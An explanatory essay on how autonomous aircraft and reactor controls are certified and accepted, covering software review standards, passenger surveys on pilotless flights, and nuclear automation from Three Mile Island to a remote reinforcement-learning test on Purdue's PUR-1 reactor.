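Nobody has tested airliner software for three billion hours, so regulators must be relying on other evidence, and they treat physical breakdowns and design errors differently. Parts such as sensors and computers wear out or break at rates that engineers can measure, and fitting spares makes a total loss very unlikely. A design error is present in every copy of a program, so a spare computer running the same program does not help, and regulators instead look at how the engineers did their work.

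DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, requires more work when a failure would have worse consequences. For the most critical programs, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and a second person often verifies the result. The tests must also cover the program's logic thoroughly. For example, if a program acts when "the flaps are up and the speed is low", the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

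Merlin, a US company that wants its system to fly an aircraft from take-off to touchdown, is going through this process in New Zealand. In 2023 the country's regulator accepted the company's plans for developing the software. In August 2026 Merlin announced that it had completed the third stage of the software review (Ryan, 2026, *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*). In that stage the regulator examined whether Merlin had tested the software against the requirements set earlier. The FAA is following the work so that it can later recognise the result, but Merlin does not yet have final certification.

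A review of this kind does not produce a failure rate, and it cannot catch errors in the requirements themselves. MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so checking its code against the requirements would not have exposed the mistake of relying on one sensor and a quick response from the pilots.

Mathematical proof can show more than tests can, because it covers every possible input. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start, with few interacting parts and simple behaviour when something fails. A proof still has to start from a correct description of what the system should do.

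### Why learned software is harder to certify

Both methods work best when people have written down what the program should do, but for some tasks nobody can. Engineers can specify that an aircraft must stay above a certain speed, but they can't list every pattern of pixels that is a runway or every sound that is the word "descend". Instead, they collect examples and train a model on them, and the examples largely serve as the specification. If no example includes a runway half covered by snow and the model fails to recognize one, nobody can point to a requirement that this failure violates.

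Tracing code to requirements also loses most of its value. The code that runs a trained neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, in the same order for every input. A few tests can run nearly all of this code without showing whether the network recognises runways. The network's behaviour depends on its learned numbers, often millions of them, and an inspector cannot match any single one to a requirement.

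Merlin's communication software, for example, uses machine learning to interpret controllers' spoken instructions, generate replies and turn headings, altitudes and speeds into commands for the flight computer. Merlin says it has agreed with New Zealand's regulator on what evidence it must supply for these functions, but this does not mean the software will pass the required tests.

The bound of 3/*n* suggests how a learned component could still be used in an aircraft. Showing that the software misunderstands fewer than one instruction in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free instructions in a row, with a realistic mix of accents, phrases and radio noise. That test is feasible, unlike one for a rate of one in a billion. Designers can then add an independent check by having the software repeat each instruction aloud, as pilots normally do, so that the controller can correct it. If controllers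 miss one wrong reply in 100, about one instruction in a million leads to an uncorrected mistake. These figures are illustrative, and they hold only if the noise that confuses the software doesn't also stop the controller from hearing the reply.

Fixed rules can provide another check by rejecting commands that would fly the aircraft into a mountain or below its stall speed, but they cannot catch every mistake. If the software interprets an instruction to climb to 5,000 feet as 9,000, the resulting command is reasonable in itself, but another aircraft may be at that altitude. Reliable's Caravan uses radar and ACAS X, the collision avoidance system with a computed table, to avoid other aircraft. Albuquerque International Sunport's *Reliable Robotics, City of Albuquerque Aviation Department Partner to Enhance Aviation Safety* (2026) adds that the FAA has accepted the company's certification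 plans. This acceptance settles how the company will seek approval but does not grant it.

### Forecasts, dates and why cargo comes first

In 2017 analysts at the Swiss bank UBS forecast that the technology for pilotless planes could arrive by about 2025. They were roughly right if they meant only that a small aircraft could take off, cross a region and land by itself, but as of December 2026 no airline sells seats on a pilotless airliner. In 2025 Joby still had a safety pilot on every flight of its military exercise, and EASA concluded that researchers could not show that flying with only one pilot during cruise is as safe as flying with two.

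EASA's own AI roadmap is more cautious. Its second edition, from 2023, projected that AI would begin assisting airline crews around 2025 and that autonomous airline flights would start no earlier than 2035. It sorts AI systems into three levels. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 the person and the system work as a team, and at level 3 the system decides and acts largely by itself, with or without a person who can step in. The levels apply to learned systems, so an autopilot that follows fixed rules can have full control of an aircraft without counting as level 3.

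Companies mostly announce dates for building and demonstrating aircraft rather than for certification, which they don't control. Elroy plans to have its first production Chaparral built in late 2026, but its $5 billion backlog consists of non-binding agreements. Reliable plans cargo flights from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango in Colorado under the trial programme. *Reliable Robotics Raises $115M, Valuation Tops $1 Billion* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in October. The valuation indicates what investors expect to earn if the FAA approves the system, but not how often the system fails.

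FreightWaves' *Reliable Robotics achieves milestone for uncrewed cargo flight* reports that aviation experts expect uncrewed flight to begin with small freighters and spread to larger ones. Pilots are in short supply, and remote piloting could bring air service to more small communities. Whether it would also reduce the need for pilots is less certain. Robinson Helicopter's *Robinson Unmanned R44 AIRTRUCK Demonstrates Offshore Cargo Capabilities at Acadiana Regional Airport* describes a cargo helicopter that needed one remote pilot and one person on the ground team. An operator needs fewer pilots only if each one can supervise several aircraft, and then two aircraft may need the same pilot's help at once.

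The strongest reason to start with cargo is that a crash kills nobody on board. Suppose a crewed freighter crashes once in 100,000 hours, half of the crashes kill the pilot, and one in 50 kills someone on the ground. In a million hours, 10 crashes would cause 5.2 deaths on average. An uncrewed freighter that crashed five times as often would cause one death. These numbers are invented, but an uncrewed aircraft can crash more often and still save lives.

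People on the ground would see it differently, because in this example their risk is five times as high and they don't benefit from removing the pilot. Routes over unpopulated areas would reduce that risk, so the flight over houses in Houma is a more demanding test than the same flight over the Gulf. The risk to other aircraft does not shrink in the same way, because a freighter with nobody on board can still hit an airliner full of people. Its ability to detect and avoid traffic therefore has to be as good as if it were carrying passengers.

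## Whether passengers would board an aircraft with no pilot

Unlike a cargo operator, an airline that wanted to fly passengers without pilots would have to persuade people to board as well as get a regulator's approval. In most surveys only a minority say they would board, but the answers vary a great deal with the question asked, and many reluctant passengers say a good safety record would change their minds.

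### What people say in surveys

The best-known figures come from a 2017 UBS survey of 8,000 air passengers. Swissinfo's *Would you take a pilotless plane?* quotes the UBS report as saying that 54% were unlikely to take a pilotless flight, 17% were likely to, and half would not buy a ticket even if it was cheaper. Nusca (2017), in *1 in 2 People Say They Won’t Fly*, overstated the first figure by writing that 54% "refuse to board". Americans were the most willing, at 27%, and the French and Germans the least, according to Fox Business' *Airlines and passengers to benefit from pilotless planes, says new study*.

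Other surveys have produced very different numbers. Stewart and Harris (2019), in *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, cite a 2003 survey in which 10.5% of respondents would have flown on an uncrewed aircraft. Matt Vance, a researcher at St. Louis University, later wrote 16 versions of a story about an autonomous airliner, each with eight encouraging or discouraging details, according to AVweb's *Behind The Unmanned Airliner Research Study*. AVweb's *Research* reports that 44% of his 1,506 respondents rated their chance of boarding above 50%. Stewart and Harris give a lower figure, 34.8%, from a paper Vance published with a colleague in 2015. Creedy (2019), in *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft*, reports the highest figures, from a survey of more than 22,000 people for the software company ANSYS.

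The most recent of these studies is *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), from Kingston University London. Of the 312 passengers who answered its online survey, 23% said they would definitely or probably board, while 61% said they were unlikely or very unlikely to.

| Survey | People | Willing | What counts as willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance | 1,506 | 44% | A better than even chance of boarding |
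| UBS, 2017 | 8,000 | 17% | "Likely" to take a pilotless flight |
| ANSYS, 2019 | Over 22,000 | 58% | Willing within the next ten years |
| ANSYS, 2019 | Over 22,000 | 70% | Willing at some time in their lives |
| Kingston, 2025 | 312 | 23% | "Definitely" or "probably" |

We can't tell from these figures whether acceptance has risen or fallen over time, because the survey questions differ too much. Agreeing to fly at some point in one's life is a weak commitment. Vance's readers had to assume that the technology already existed, whereas UBS asked about something most people had never considered, and 29% of its respondents were neither likely nor unlikely to fly.

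The Kingston sample probably overstates willingness, since 93% of the passengers were aged 18 to 34, the age group that UBS had found most open to the idea. The researchers also questioned 15 professional pilots. Fourteen agreed that automation had made flying safer, but 12 (80%) opposed removing pilots from the cockpit. With so small a sample, the share of all pilots who are opposed could be anywhere from 52% to 96%. About 70% saw pilotless aircraft as a long-term threat to pilots' jobs, so their opposition is partly self-interested. They also know more than passengers about what can go wrong.

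### A pilot on board, a pilot on the ground or a computer

A person on the ground can still fly an aircraft with an empty cockpit. To separate the effect of an empty cockpit from that of having no human pilot, Rice, Kraemer and colleagues (2014), in *Passengers from India and the United States Have Differential Opinions*, asked 104 Americans and 97 Indians to imagine nine flights. The pilot was a person in the cockpit, a person on the ground or a computer, and the passenger was the participant, the participant's child or a colleague. Participants rated their comfort, trust and willingness from −3 to +3, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

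Participants of both nationalities gave a pilot in the cockpit a clearly positive score, and gave a pilot on the ground and a computer negative scores that were almost identical. People were more reluctant when their child was the passenger, but this mattered much less than the type of pilot.

The Americans had stronger views in both directions. Rice and colleagues suggest that Indian culture encourages more trust in what the authorities have approved. But they did not measure that trust, and the Indians may instead have used the ends of the scale less.

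Kim and Zhang (2025), in *Willingness to use urban air mobility (UAM) as an airport shuttle*, found the same pattern in a much larger sample. They asked 1,613 South Koreans about taking an air taxi to the airport. About 58% would use one with a pilot on board, while about 31% each would use one with a pilot on the ground or a fully autonomous one. The options also differed in speed, range and starting date. The autonomous taxi was twice as fast as the piloted one, which should have made it more attractive, but it would not be available until 2035.

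Women and men were about equally willing to fly with a pilot on board. Without one, the odds that a woman gave a more favourable answer were 0.69 times a man's for the remotely piloted taxi and 0.54 times for the autonomous one. Kim and Zhang suggest that the two 31% figures may be identical because people care mainly about having a pilot on board, or because they are too unfamiliar with both alternatives to tell them apart.

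A NASA experiment gave a different result. In *Public Trust and Acceptance for Concepts of Remotely Operated Urban Air Mobility*, Chancey and Politowicz (2020) randomly assigned 200 Americans to read about one of five kinds of air taxi, then measured their intention to use it on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Who is in charge | Average intention to use |
|---|---|
| Pilot on board | 55.6 |
| Pilot on the ground, flying one aircraft without automation | 46.7 |
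| Pilot on the ground, flying one aircraft with help from automation | 56.6 |
| Operator on the ground, watching many aircraft and able to take over | 53.0 |
| Computer, with a person on the ground sending it information | 48.7 |

Here the pilot on board has hardly any advantage. The largest gap is nine points, which chance could easily produce with about 40 people in each group. The true difference could be anything from 24 points in favour of the pilot on board to 6 points against.

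The design of the experiments may explain much of the disagreement. Participants in Rice's study and in Kim and Zhang's judged every option, so they could compare an empty cockpit with an occupied one, while each person in the NASA experiment saw only one option. *How Nationality, Weather, Wind, and Distance Affect Consumer Willingness to Fly* reports a later experiment that fits this explanation. Its participants rated only autonomous flights, in 12 combinations of weather, wind and distance. The 137 Indians were generally positive except in the most extreme conditions, although the Indians in the 2014 study had rated a computer pilot negatively. The 161 Americans were generally negative except in perfect conditions.

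If comparison does cause much of the reluctance, demand for an airline's pilotless flights would depend on whether it also sells flights with a pilot. Most passengers offered both would choose the pilot, but an airline doesn't need a majority to start. On a route with ten flights a day, the 17% in the UBS survey who were likely to fly without a pilot could fill one or two of them.

Researchers have also asked pilots whether they would fly near uncrewed aircraft. In *Collegiate Pilots' Willingness to Pilot an Aircraft in UAS Integrated Airspace*, Ozyurek (2026) asked 52 student pilots in Michigan about two hypothetical flights, one near remotely piloted aircraft and one near autonomous ones. Their willingness to fly did not differ significantly between the two. Everyone read about the remotely piloted aircraft first. In both cases, rules kept the uncrewed aircraft apart from the students'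 own, so the students had little reason to care whether a person controlled them. Ryan (2026), in *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy*, quotes Ozyurek calling the result "inconclusive" and contrasts it with a 2022 study of 380 American pilots. The professionals in that study were more willing to fly among air taxis with a pilot on board than among remotely monitored ones.

### What a cheaper ticket can and can't do

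Lee, Kim and Sim (2019), in *Mode choice behavior analysis of air transport*, modelled how travellers would choose between ordinary and remotely piloted airliners. They concluded that the remotely piloted flight must be cheaper to compete, with a larger discount for women, older people and frequent travellers. Rice and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which passengers felt more negative about a computer than about a human pilot, even when the ticket was discounted.

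Airlines could not offer passengers a large discount for flying without a pilot. UBS estimated that pilotless planes would save airlines about $35 billion a year, including $31 billion in pilot costs, and that American fares might fall by a tenth. Stewart and Harris put the world's average return fare in 2017 at $351 before surcharges and tax, so a tenth would be about $35.

Whether it is reasonable to turn down a $35 saving depends on how much danger the pilotless flight adds. Suppose a passenger would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. A $35 saving then makes up for an added risk of 3.5 in a million. Kim and Zhang told their respondents that flying causes about 0.05 deaths per billion kilometres. Over a return trip of 4,000 km, that is a risk of 0.2 in a million, so this passenger should refuse the cheaper ticket only if the pilotless aircraft is more than 18 times as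 dangerous as an ordinary one.

Even if Joby's automated Caravan had flown 800 hours without ever needing its safety pilot, that would not rule out a failure rate as high as once in 270 hours. People who refuse to board today are therefore not misjudging the evidence, though they would be if they still refused for safety reasons after a long record had shown that the risk was small.

### The record people want to see

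A safety record influences people's answers more than anything else in these surveys. When the Kingston researchers asked passengers to suppose that pilotless aircraft had a better safety record than human-flown ones, 78% said they were likely (47%) or highly likely (31%) to fly, compared with 23% who would board without that assurance. When asked what would influence them most, 223 of the 312 chose a proven safety record, the most common answer, while 156 chose cost.

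Far fewer people seem willing to board on a promise of equal safety. Kim and Zhang told their respondents that air taxis should be about as safe as aeroplanes before they entered service, but only 31% would use one without a pilot. The two studies differ in country, aircraft and wording, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 31% and 78% to the safety record. But it makes sense for people to give more weight to a record than to an expectation. The Kingston question didn't specify how much better the record was, so we can't tell whether people want a machine to be slightly safer than a pilot or ten times as safe.

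Stewart and Harris held focus groups with 18 people about airliners with one pilot. The participants considered such flights dangerous until proven safe, and wanted statistics from test flights and a description of the back-up plan. Ison (2024) found in *Consumer Willingness to Fly on Advanced Air Mobility (AAM)* that most of 975 Americans were interested in flying on electric air taxis but planned to wait.

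One detail that made Vance's readers more willing to board was 25 years of uneventful autonomous cargo flights. Requiring a record that long would not be absurd, because showing that an aircraft has no more than one serious accident per million hours takes about three million hours without one. A fleet of 100 freighters, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need ten years to do that. Showing that they were as safe as modern airliners would take longer, since airliners have a lower accident rate than that.

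If everyone waits for others to go first, a pilotless passenger service can never build a safety record. Operators can build one with cargo flights, but those flights don't show how the service would handle a sick passenger or an evacuation.

### Someone who can step in, and someone who shares the risk

In the focus groups, people were more comfortable with automation if somebody on the ground could override it. They also worried that the connection might fail or that someone might hack the autopilot. They were discussing an aircraft that still had one pilot on board, so the person on the ground was a back-up rather than a replacement. Their preference therefore does not necessarily contradict the experiments in which a pilot on the ground was no better than a computer.

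Seeing the remote pilot may increase passengers' trust. Johnson (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing User Trust in Urban Air Mobility Autonomous Passenger Systems*, tested 40 people on two simulated air taxi flights, one without a display and one with written information, a voice, or a video of a remote pilot in professional or casual clothes. Those who saw the professionally dressed pilot reported significantly higher trust in the aircraft. Only about ten people tried each display, so the result needs repeating. An airline could also raise trust this way without making the flight safer, because passengers can't judge from a pilot's clothes whether the control link works.

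A pilot on board also shares the passengers' risk. This could explain why moving the pilot to the ground was as unpopular as removing the pilot altogether, but so could the fact that a pilot on board can feel the aircraft move and doesn't depend on a radio link. The NASA experiment comes closest to separating these reasons. People who read about the pilot on the ground trusted that pilot less, and this accounted for a drop of about 13 points in their intention to fly. Doubts about how the pilot worked and about the pilot's purpose contributed to the drop, but doubts about performance did not contribute significantly. That is consistent with a concern about shared risk, though nobody asked the participants about it directly.

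Having a pilot on board who shares the risk protects passengers from carelessness, but not from a pilot who wants to die. All four focus groups brought up the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a pilot deliberately killed himself and everyone else on board. One participant preferred having two pilots in case one went rogue. The crash is also the best argument for a machine that can block a fatal command.

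### Regulators and someone to blame

Few passengers could assess an aircraft's safety for themselves, so a regulator's approval would presumably matter a great deal. Ten of the 15 Kingston pilots (67%) called worldwide regulatory approval essential. Ozyurek suggests that his student pilots may have relied on the regulations rather than on who controlled the other aircraft, but he did not measure their confidence in the regulations. None of the experiments described here compared an approved aircraft with an unapproved one. Many flyers planned to avoid the 737 MAX even after regulators had cleared it to return, which suggests that approval reassures people less once an approved aircraft has crashed.

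There is even less evidence about blame. One Kingston pilot wrote that removing the crew removes "the conscience of the flight". Without a captain, responsibility for a crash would be spread among the designers, the airline and the regulator, and passengers might reasonably fear that each would blame the others. Blame matters for safety because a company that expects to pay for a crash has a reason to prevent one. A law that made the airline liable whatever the cause would preserve that incentive without a pilot. An experiment could easily test whether such a law would also persuade people to board.

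### Familiarity and the first accident

Passengers already rely on machines more than they realise. According to Salon's *Despite consumer worries, the future of aviation will be more automated* (2019), an article by researchers in this field, survey participants tend to think that pilots fly by hand much more than they do. The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about flying are more willing to give up the pilot. In Kim and Zhang's survey, people who flew abroad more than three times a year were more willing to use every kind of air taxi, perhaps because they had more use for one. In Vance's survey, 36% of the readers of AVweb, an aviation news site, would probably have boarded, compared with 44% of all respondents. These readers may know how often the crew has to correct the autopilot, as well as how much it does.

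Durmuşçelebi (2026), in *Passenger acceptance of AI-controlled flight operations*, studied how 258 participants judged AI-controlled flights, which they had never tried. Those with more trust in the flights saw them as less risky and more useful, and perceived usefulness was the best predictor of whether participants intended to fly. Expected ease of use made no difference. The analysis assumes that trust leads to these judgments, but people may say they trust such flights because they already like the idea.

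Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in some cities, so some people will ride in a vehicle with nobody at the controls. This doesn't contradict the surveys, because a taxi company can fill its cars even if most people in the city refuse to ride. Unlike an aircraft, a taxi can pull over if something goes wrong, and a nervous customer can try a five-minute ride before a longer one. One person in the focus groups asked how engineers could automate an airliner if they could not yet get driverless cars right.

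Experiments on algorithm aversion found that people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, and a single early crash might keep passengers off pilotless aircraft for years. That reaction would be less irrational than it sounds, because a first crash is stronger evidence about safety than a crash after many flights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers are 95% sure a new pilotless airliner crashes once in two million flights, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate is once in 200,000. In the first 100,000 flights, the probability of a crash is about 5% if the engineers are right and 39% if they are wrong. A crash in that period should therefore reduce their confidence from 95% to about 70%. After 20 million flights with the expected ten crashes, an eleventh should barely change their confidence.

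### Should regulators follow public opinion?

Suppose that pilotless airliners became safer than crewed ones and most passengers still refused to board. One argument for respecting their wishes is that they would be the ones on the aircraft. Fear is also a harm in itself, even when the danger is small. *Which passenger emotions mediate the relationship*, a report of two studies, found that anger, fear and happiness helped explain how the arrangement of pilots affected willingness to fly.

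Ignoring public fear could also cost lives. The figures that Kim and Zhang gave their respondents put the risk of travelling by private car at 3.1 deaths per billion kilometres, 62 times the figure for aeroplanes. Suppose that removing pilots halved the risk of flying, from 0.05 to 0.025, but that a share *x* of passengers drove instead. The average risk per billion kilometres would be:

0.025 × (1 − *x*) + 3.1 × *x*

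This exceeds the original 0.05 when *x* is above 0.8%. If one passenger in 100 switched to driving the same distance, more people would die than before. The calculation applies only to trips that people can make by car, and only if no flight with a pilot on board is available.

The case against deferring to the public is that regulators should not enforce some of its preferences. In *Perceptions of cockpit configurations*, 433 Indians and Americans were more willing to fly with any two human pilots than with none, but the Indian men were less willing to fly with two women than with other human crews. A regulator would be right to ignore the men's preference when deciding who may work as a pilot. The public can also be too trusting. If a friendly face on a screen made passengers eager to board an unproven aircraft, regulators should not approve it for that reason.

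Banning pilotless aircraft because they are unpopular would also take the choice away from the minority who want to fly in them, and would delay the safety record that might persuade everyone else. The regulator should decide whether the aircraft is safe enough, and passengers should decide whether to board. To make that choice, passengers would need airlines to tell them before they pay whether a pilot will be on board, and to offer a refund if that changes. People under the flight path and in other aircraft would have no such choice, so the regulator's safety standard has to protect them however many passengers are willing to fly.

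## Nuclear reactors: automatic shutdown, human operators and remote control

Unlike passengers, who can refuse to board an aircraft with no pilot, people who live near a nuclear reactor cannot choose who or what controls it. Engineers long ago gave machines precedence in one narrow task, shutting the reactor down when a measurement passes a set limit. Licensed operators still make most of the other decisions. In July 2026 researchers announced that computers in Idaho had adjusted the power of a small reactor in Indiana, though only by moving an extra rod that is not part of the reactor's own controls.

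### How a reactor shuts itself down

A reactor produces heat through a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium atoms and each split releases more neutrons. Control rods slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the rods up. Cutting the current drops them into the fuel, which stops the chain reaction within a few seconds. This shutdown is called a reactor trip. A power cut also makes the rods fall, so the most likely electrical failure shuts the reactor down safely.

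The reactor protection system automatically shuts down, or trips, the reactor when pressure, temperature, coolant flow or the number of neutrons passes a limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this automation. Its 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* reserves the word "autonomous" for systems trained on data.

A single sensor could fail to detect a danger or could trip the reactor for no reason. Engineers therefore install several channels, each with its own sensor, wiring and power supply, and the reactor trips only if enough of them agree. Suppose that each channel misses one real danger in 1,000, and that on any given day it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of signalling a false one. If the channels fail independently, the results are:

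| Channels that must agree | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a needless trip that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 170,000 |

With two channels, designers can reduce either kind of error only by increasing the other, while three or four channels reduce both. Many reactors require two of four channels to trigger a shutdown, which also lets technicians remove one channel for testing while the rest work as a two-of-three system.

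As with the angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX, the real benefit is smaller because one cause can disable several channels. If 1% of a channel's failures also disabled the other three, the four-channel system would miss about one danger in 100,000, which is 2,500 times as many as in the table.

A shared fault of this kind occurred at the Salem plant in New Jersey on 25 February 1983. The protection system signalled a trip, but both circuit breakers that should have cut the current stuck. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. The manual switch worked because it also powered a second release mechanism in the breakers, which the automatic signal did not use. The NRC later required plants with such breakers to connect the automatic signal to both mechanisms.

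Operators can always trip the reactor themselves, but they are not supposed to prevent an automatic trip. This makes sense because a needless trip usually means losing a day or so of electricity, whereas a missed one could destroy the reactor.

### Minutes in which nobody has to act

A trip stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. This decay heat starts at about 6% of the reactor's full power and is still about 1% an hour later. A large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power therefore produces about 180 megawatts just after a trip. Without cooling, the fuel would eventually melt. If coolant leaks out, emergency pumps start automatically to replace it.

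Designers have to show that the reactor would survive a set list of accidents even if the operators did nothing at first. Engineers say that the operators get no "credit" for acting in this period. The usual minimum before a safety analysis may count on an action in the control room differs between countries:

| Country | Usual minimum |
|---|---|
| United States and Japan | About 10 minutes |
| Canada | 15 minutes |
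| France (older reactors) | 20 minutes |
| Germany, the United Kingdom and Finland | 30 minutes |

These are conventions that include a safety margin and don't measure how fast people think. Regulators adjust them for the accident and the difficulty of the action. Some newer designs give operators much more time. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without operator action, mainly by gravity, evaporation and natural circulation.

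Pilots have only seconds to respond to a collision warning or a false activation of MCAS, and aircraft designers often cannot give them longer. Reactor designers can give operators more time by providing more water and more automatic equipment, so their safety case doesn't have to depend on operators diagnosing a fault quickly and correctly.

The rule covers what designers may rely on. It does not stop operators from acting during those first minutes or from switching off equipment that is working.

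### Three Mile Island

Operators did this at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The second of its two reactors was running at almost full power when the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped.

| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | A relief valve opens to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system |
| 8 seconds | The reactor trips automatically |
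| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open |
| 2 minutes | Emergency cooling pumps start automatically because the pressure is low |
| About 4½ minutes | An operator stops one pump and cuts the other's flow to a trickle |
| 1 hour 14 minutes to 1 hour 41 minutes | Operators stop the main coolant pumps, which are shaking badly |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a back-up valve, which stops the leak |

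The operators cut the flow because they thought the system held too much water, when it was actually losing water through the stuck valve. They were watching the level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally contains a cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure. Their training had stressed that they must never let the tank fill completely, and the level was rising. It rose because water elsewhere in the system boiled as the pressure fell, and the steam pushed water up into the tank and out through the valve. No gauge showed how much water covered the fuel.

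A misleading light made the leak harder to find. It went out when the electrical signal to open the valve stopped, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

The operators treated the high water level as a decisive fact that justified overruling the machine, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. But the machine had responded to low pressure, which the operators could also see, and a system overfilled with water should have had high pressure. Too much water might have damaged valves and pipes, but too little could melt the fuel, so the operators needed very strong evidence before cutting the flow.

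About half the core melted. More than 32,000 gallons of coolant had escaped by the time the operators closed the back-up valve. The emergency pumps, which had been supplying about 1,000 gallons a minute, could have delivered that much in little more than half an hour. The presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

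Machines also failed in this accident, and not all the people did. Equipment failures started it, and a badly designed indicator helped to hide one of them. The automatic system could not close the back-up valve, but a supervisor who had just arrived worked out that the relief valve might be leaking.

The mistake was also foreseeable. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators cut back the emergency cooling too. That reactor was at only 9% power, and the operators found the leak after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer urged their company to warn other plants, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

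After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required a reliable indication of whether relief valves are open, better ways to detect that the core is losing its cooling, and new emergency procedures. Operators can still reduce emergency cooling, but the procedures list the readings they must see first. One is a coolant temperature safely below the boiling point at the current pressure, which the operators at Three Mile Island did not have. These conditions require operators to base an override on specific readings instead of a general impression that the machine is wrong.

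### When the rules don't fit the emergency

Since 1983, US regulations have also let operators break the conditions of their licence in an emergency. The action must be immediately necessary to protect the public, and there must be no obvious way to protect them equally well within the licence. A licensed senior operator has to approve it beforehand. The rule allows for accidents that the people who write licences and procedures couldn't foresee.

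Workers in Japan faced such an emergency in March 2011 at Fukushima Daini, the sister plant of Fukushima Daiichi. All four of its reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. The tsunami then disabled the seawater pumps that removed decay heat from three of them. No automatic system could repair the flooded motors or create a new electrical supply. The staff brought in replacement motors, and about 200 people laid some nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in roughly a day to connect the pumps to the parts of the plant that still had power. All four reactors were safely cold by 15 March, and none melted.

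Daini fared better than Daiichi, where three reactors melted down, partly because it still had one working power line from outside and a usable control room, while Daiichi had lost almost all its electricity. But improvisation also mattered, because without the new cables Daini's staff would have had no lasting way to cool three of their reactors.

People at Daini had more than a day to understand the problem and added something no machine was providing, whereas those at Three Mile Island had less than five minutes and removed protection that was working. This difference justifies giving operators wide freedom to add cooling or trip the reactor, but much less freedom to stop a safety system that has started.

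### Who may change a reactor's power

In the United States, only a licensed operator may work a reactor's controls. The regulations define controls as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power. Anyone who uses other equipment that could affect the power needs the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator at the controls, and an operator must be there whenever the reactor is running. Electricity grid dispatchers can therefore ask a plant for less power but may not turn the reactor down themselves.

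Plants have long used rule-based automation within these limits, for example to hold the temperature steady. For AI, the NRC has set out five levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | People and rule-based automation |
| 1, insight | Gives guidance that does not affect safety or control | A person |
| 2, collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety or control | A person checks them and carries them out |
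| 3, operation | Makes decisions and operates equipment | The AI, with a person supervising |
| 4, fully autonomous | Operates, controls and adapts | The AI, without human intervention |

At levels 1 and 2 the AI gives advice, and at levels 3 and 4 it has control. The NRC calls the levels "notional" and uses them to indicate how closely it may need to examine a system, not to permit operation at a given level. A protection system that trips the reactor whether or not the operators agree is at level 0, because it contains no AI.

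In October 2024 the NRC finished comparing its regulations and more than 500 guides with possible uses of AI. It describes the existing framework as generally sufficient, with some areas that need clearer guidance. One of the gaps that Nuclear Engineering International lists is in guidance written for plants with people present. This guidance explains how to keep control room air breathable during an accident, but if AI ran the plant, that advice might have to focus on protecting the equipment instead.

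### A computer in Idaho and a rod in Indiana

Purdue University's research reactor, PUR-1, is convenient for testing remote control because it is tiny and entirely digital. The university built it in 1962 and replaced its dials and knobs with digital controls in 2019. Curtiss-Wright, which supplied the new system, gives the reactor's licensed power as 10 kilowatts. Purdue's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) compares its output to that of about ten microwave ovens. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island could produce about 280,000 times as much heat as PUR-1.

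Idaho National Laboratory announced the test on 13 July in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). Computers at the laboratory calculated how a control rod in PUR-1 should move and sent the commands through a cloud service in Virginia. At first they used an ordinary control loop, which measures the power, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. The team then made the loop more autonomous with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The computers smoothed out small changes in power, and nobody at Purdue had to move a control rod by hand.

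The laboratory calls this a first, but Patel (2026) limits the claim to the United States in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, a September article in POWER magazine. The laboratory did not publish how long the test lasted or how large the power changes were, so outsiders can't judge how well the learned controller performed or whether it did better than the ordinary control loop.

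Purdue engineers Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) explain in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* that data from the reactor's control system can only flow outwards. Commands from outside reach only a separate test rig in the reactor pool. The rig's motor moves an auxiliary rod of indium foils in a sealed plastic container, which slightly changes the number of neutrons. Outside commands cannot move the reactor's three control rods.

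Physics explains why the size of the rod's effect matters. A few of the neutrons in a reactor appear seconds after the atoms split, and these delayed neutrons slow every change in power enough for people and machines to control it. Engineers measure a push towards higher power as reactivity, *ρ*. Leaving out a term too small to matter here, reactivity is related to the time *T* in which the power grows 2.7-fold by:

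*ρ* = Σ *β*ᵢ/(1 + *λ*ᵢ*T*)

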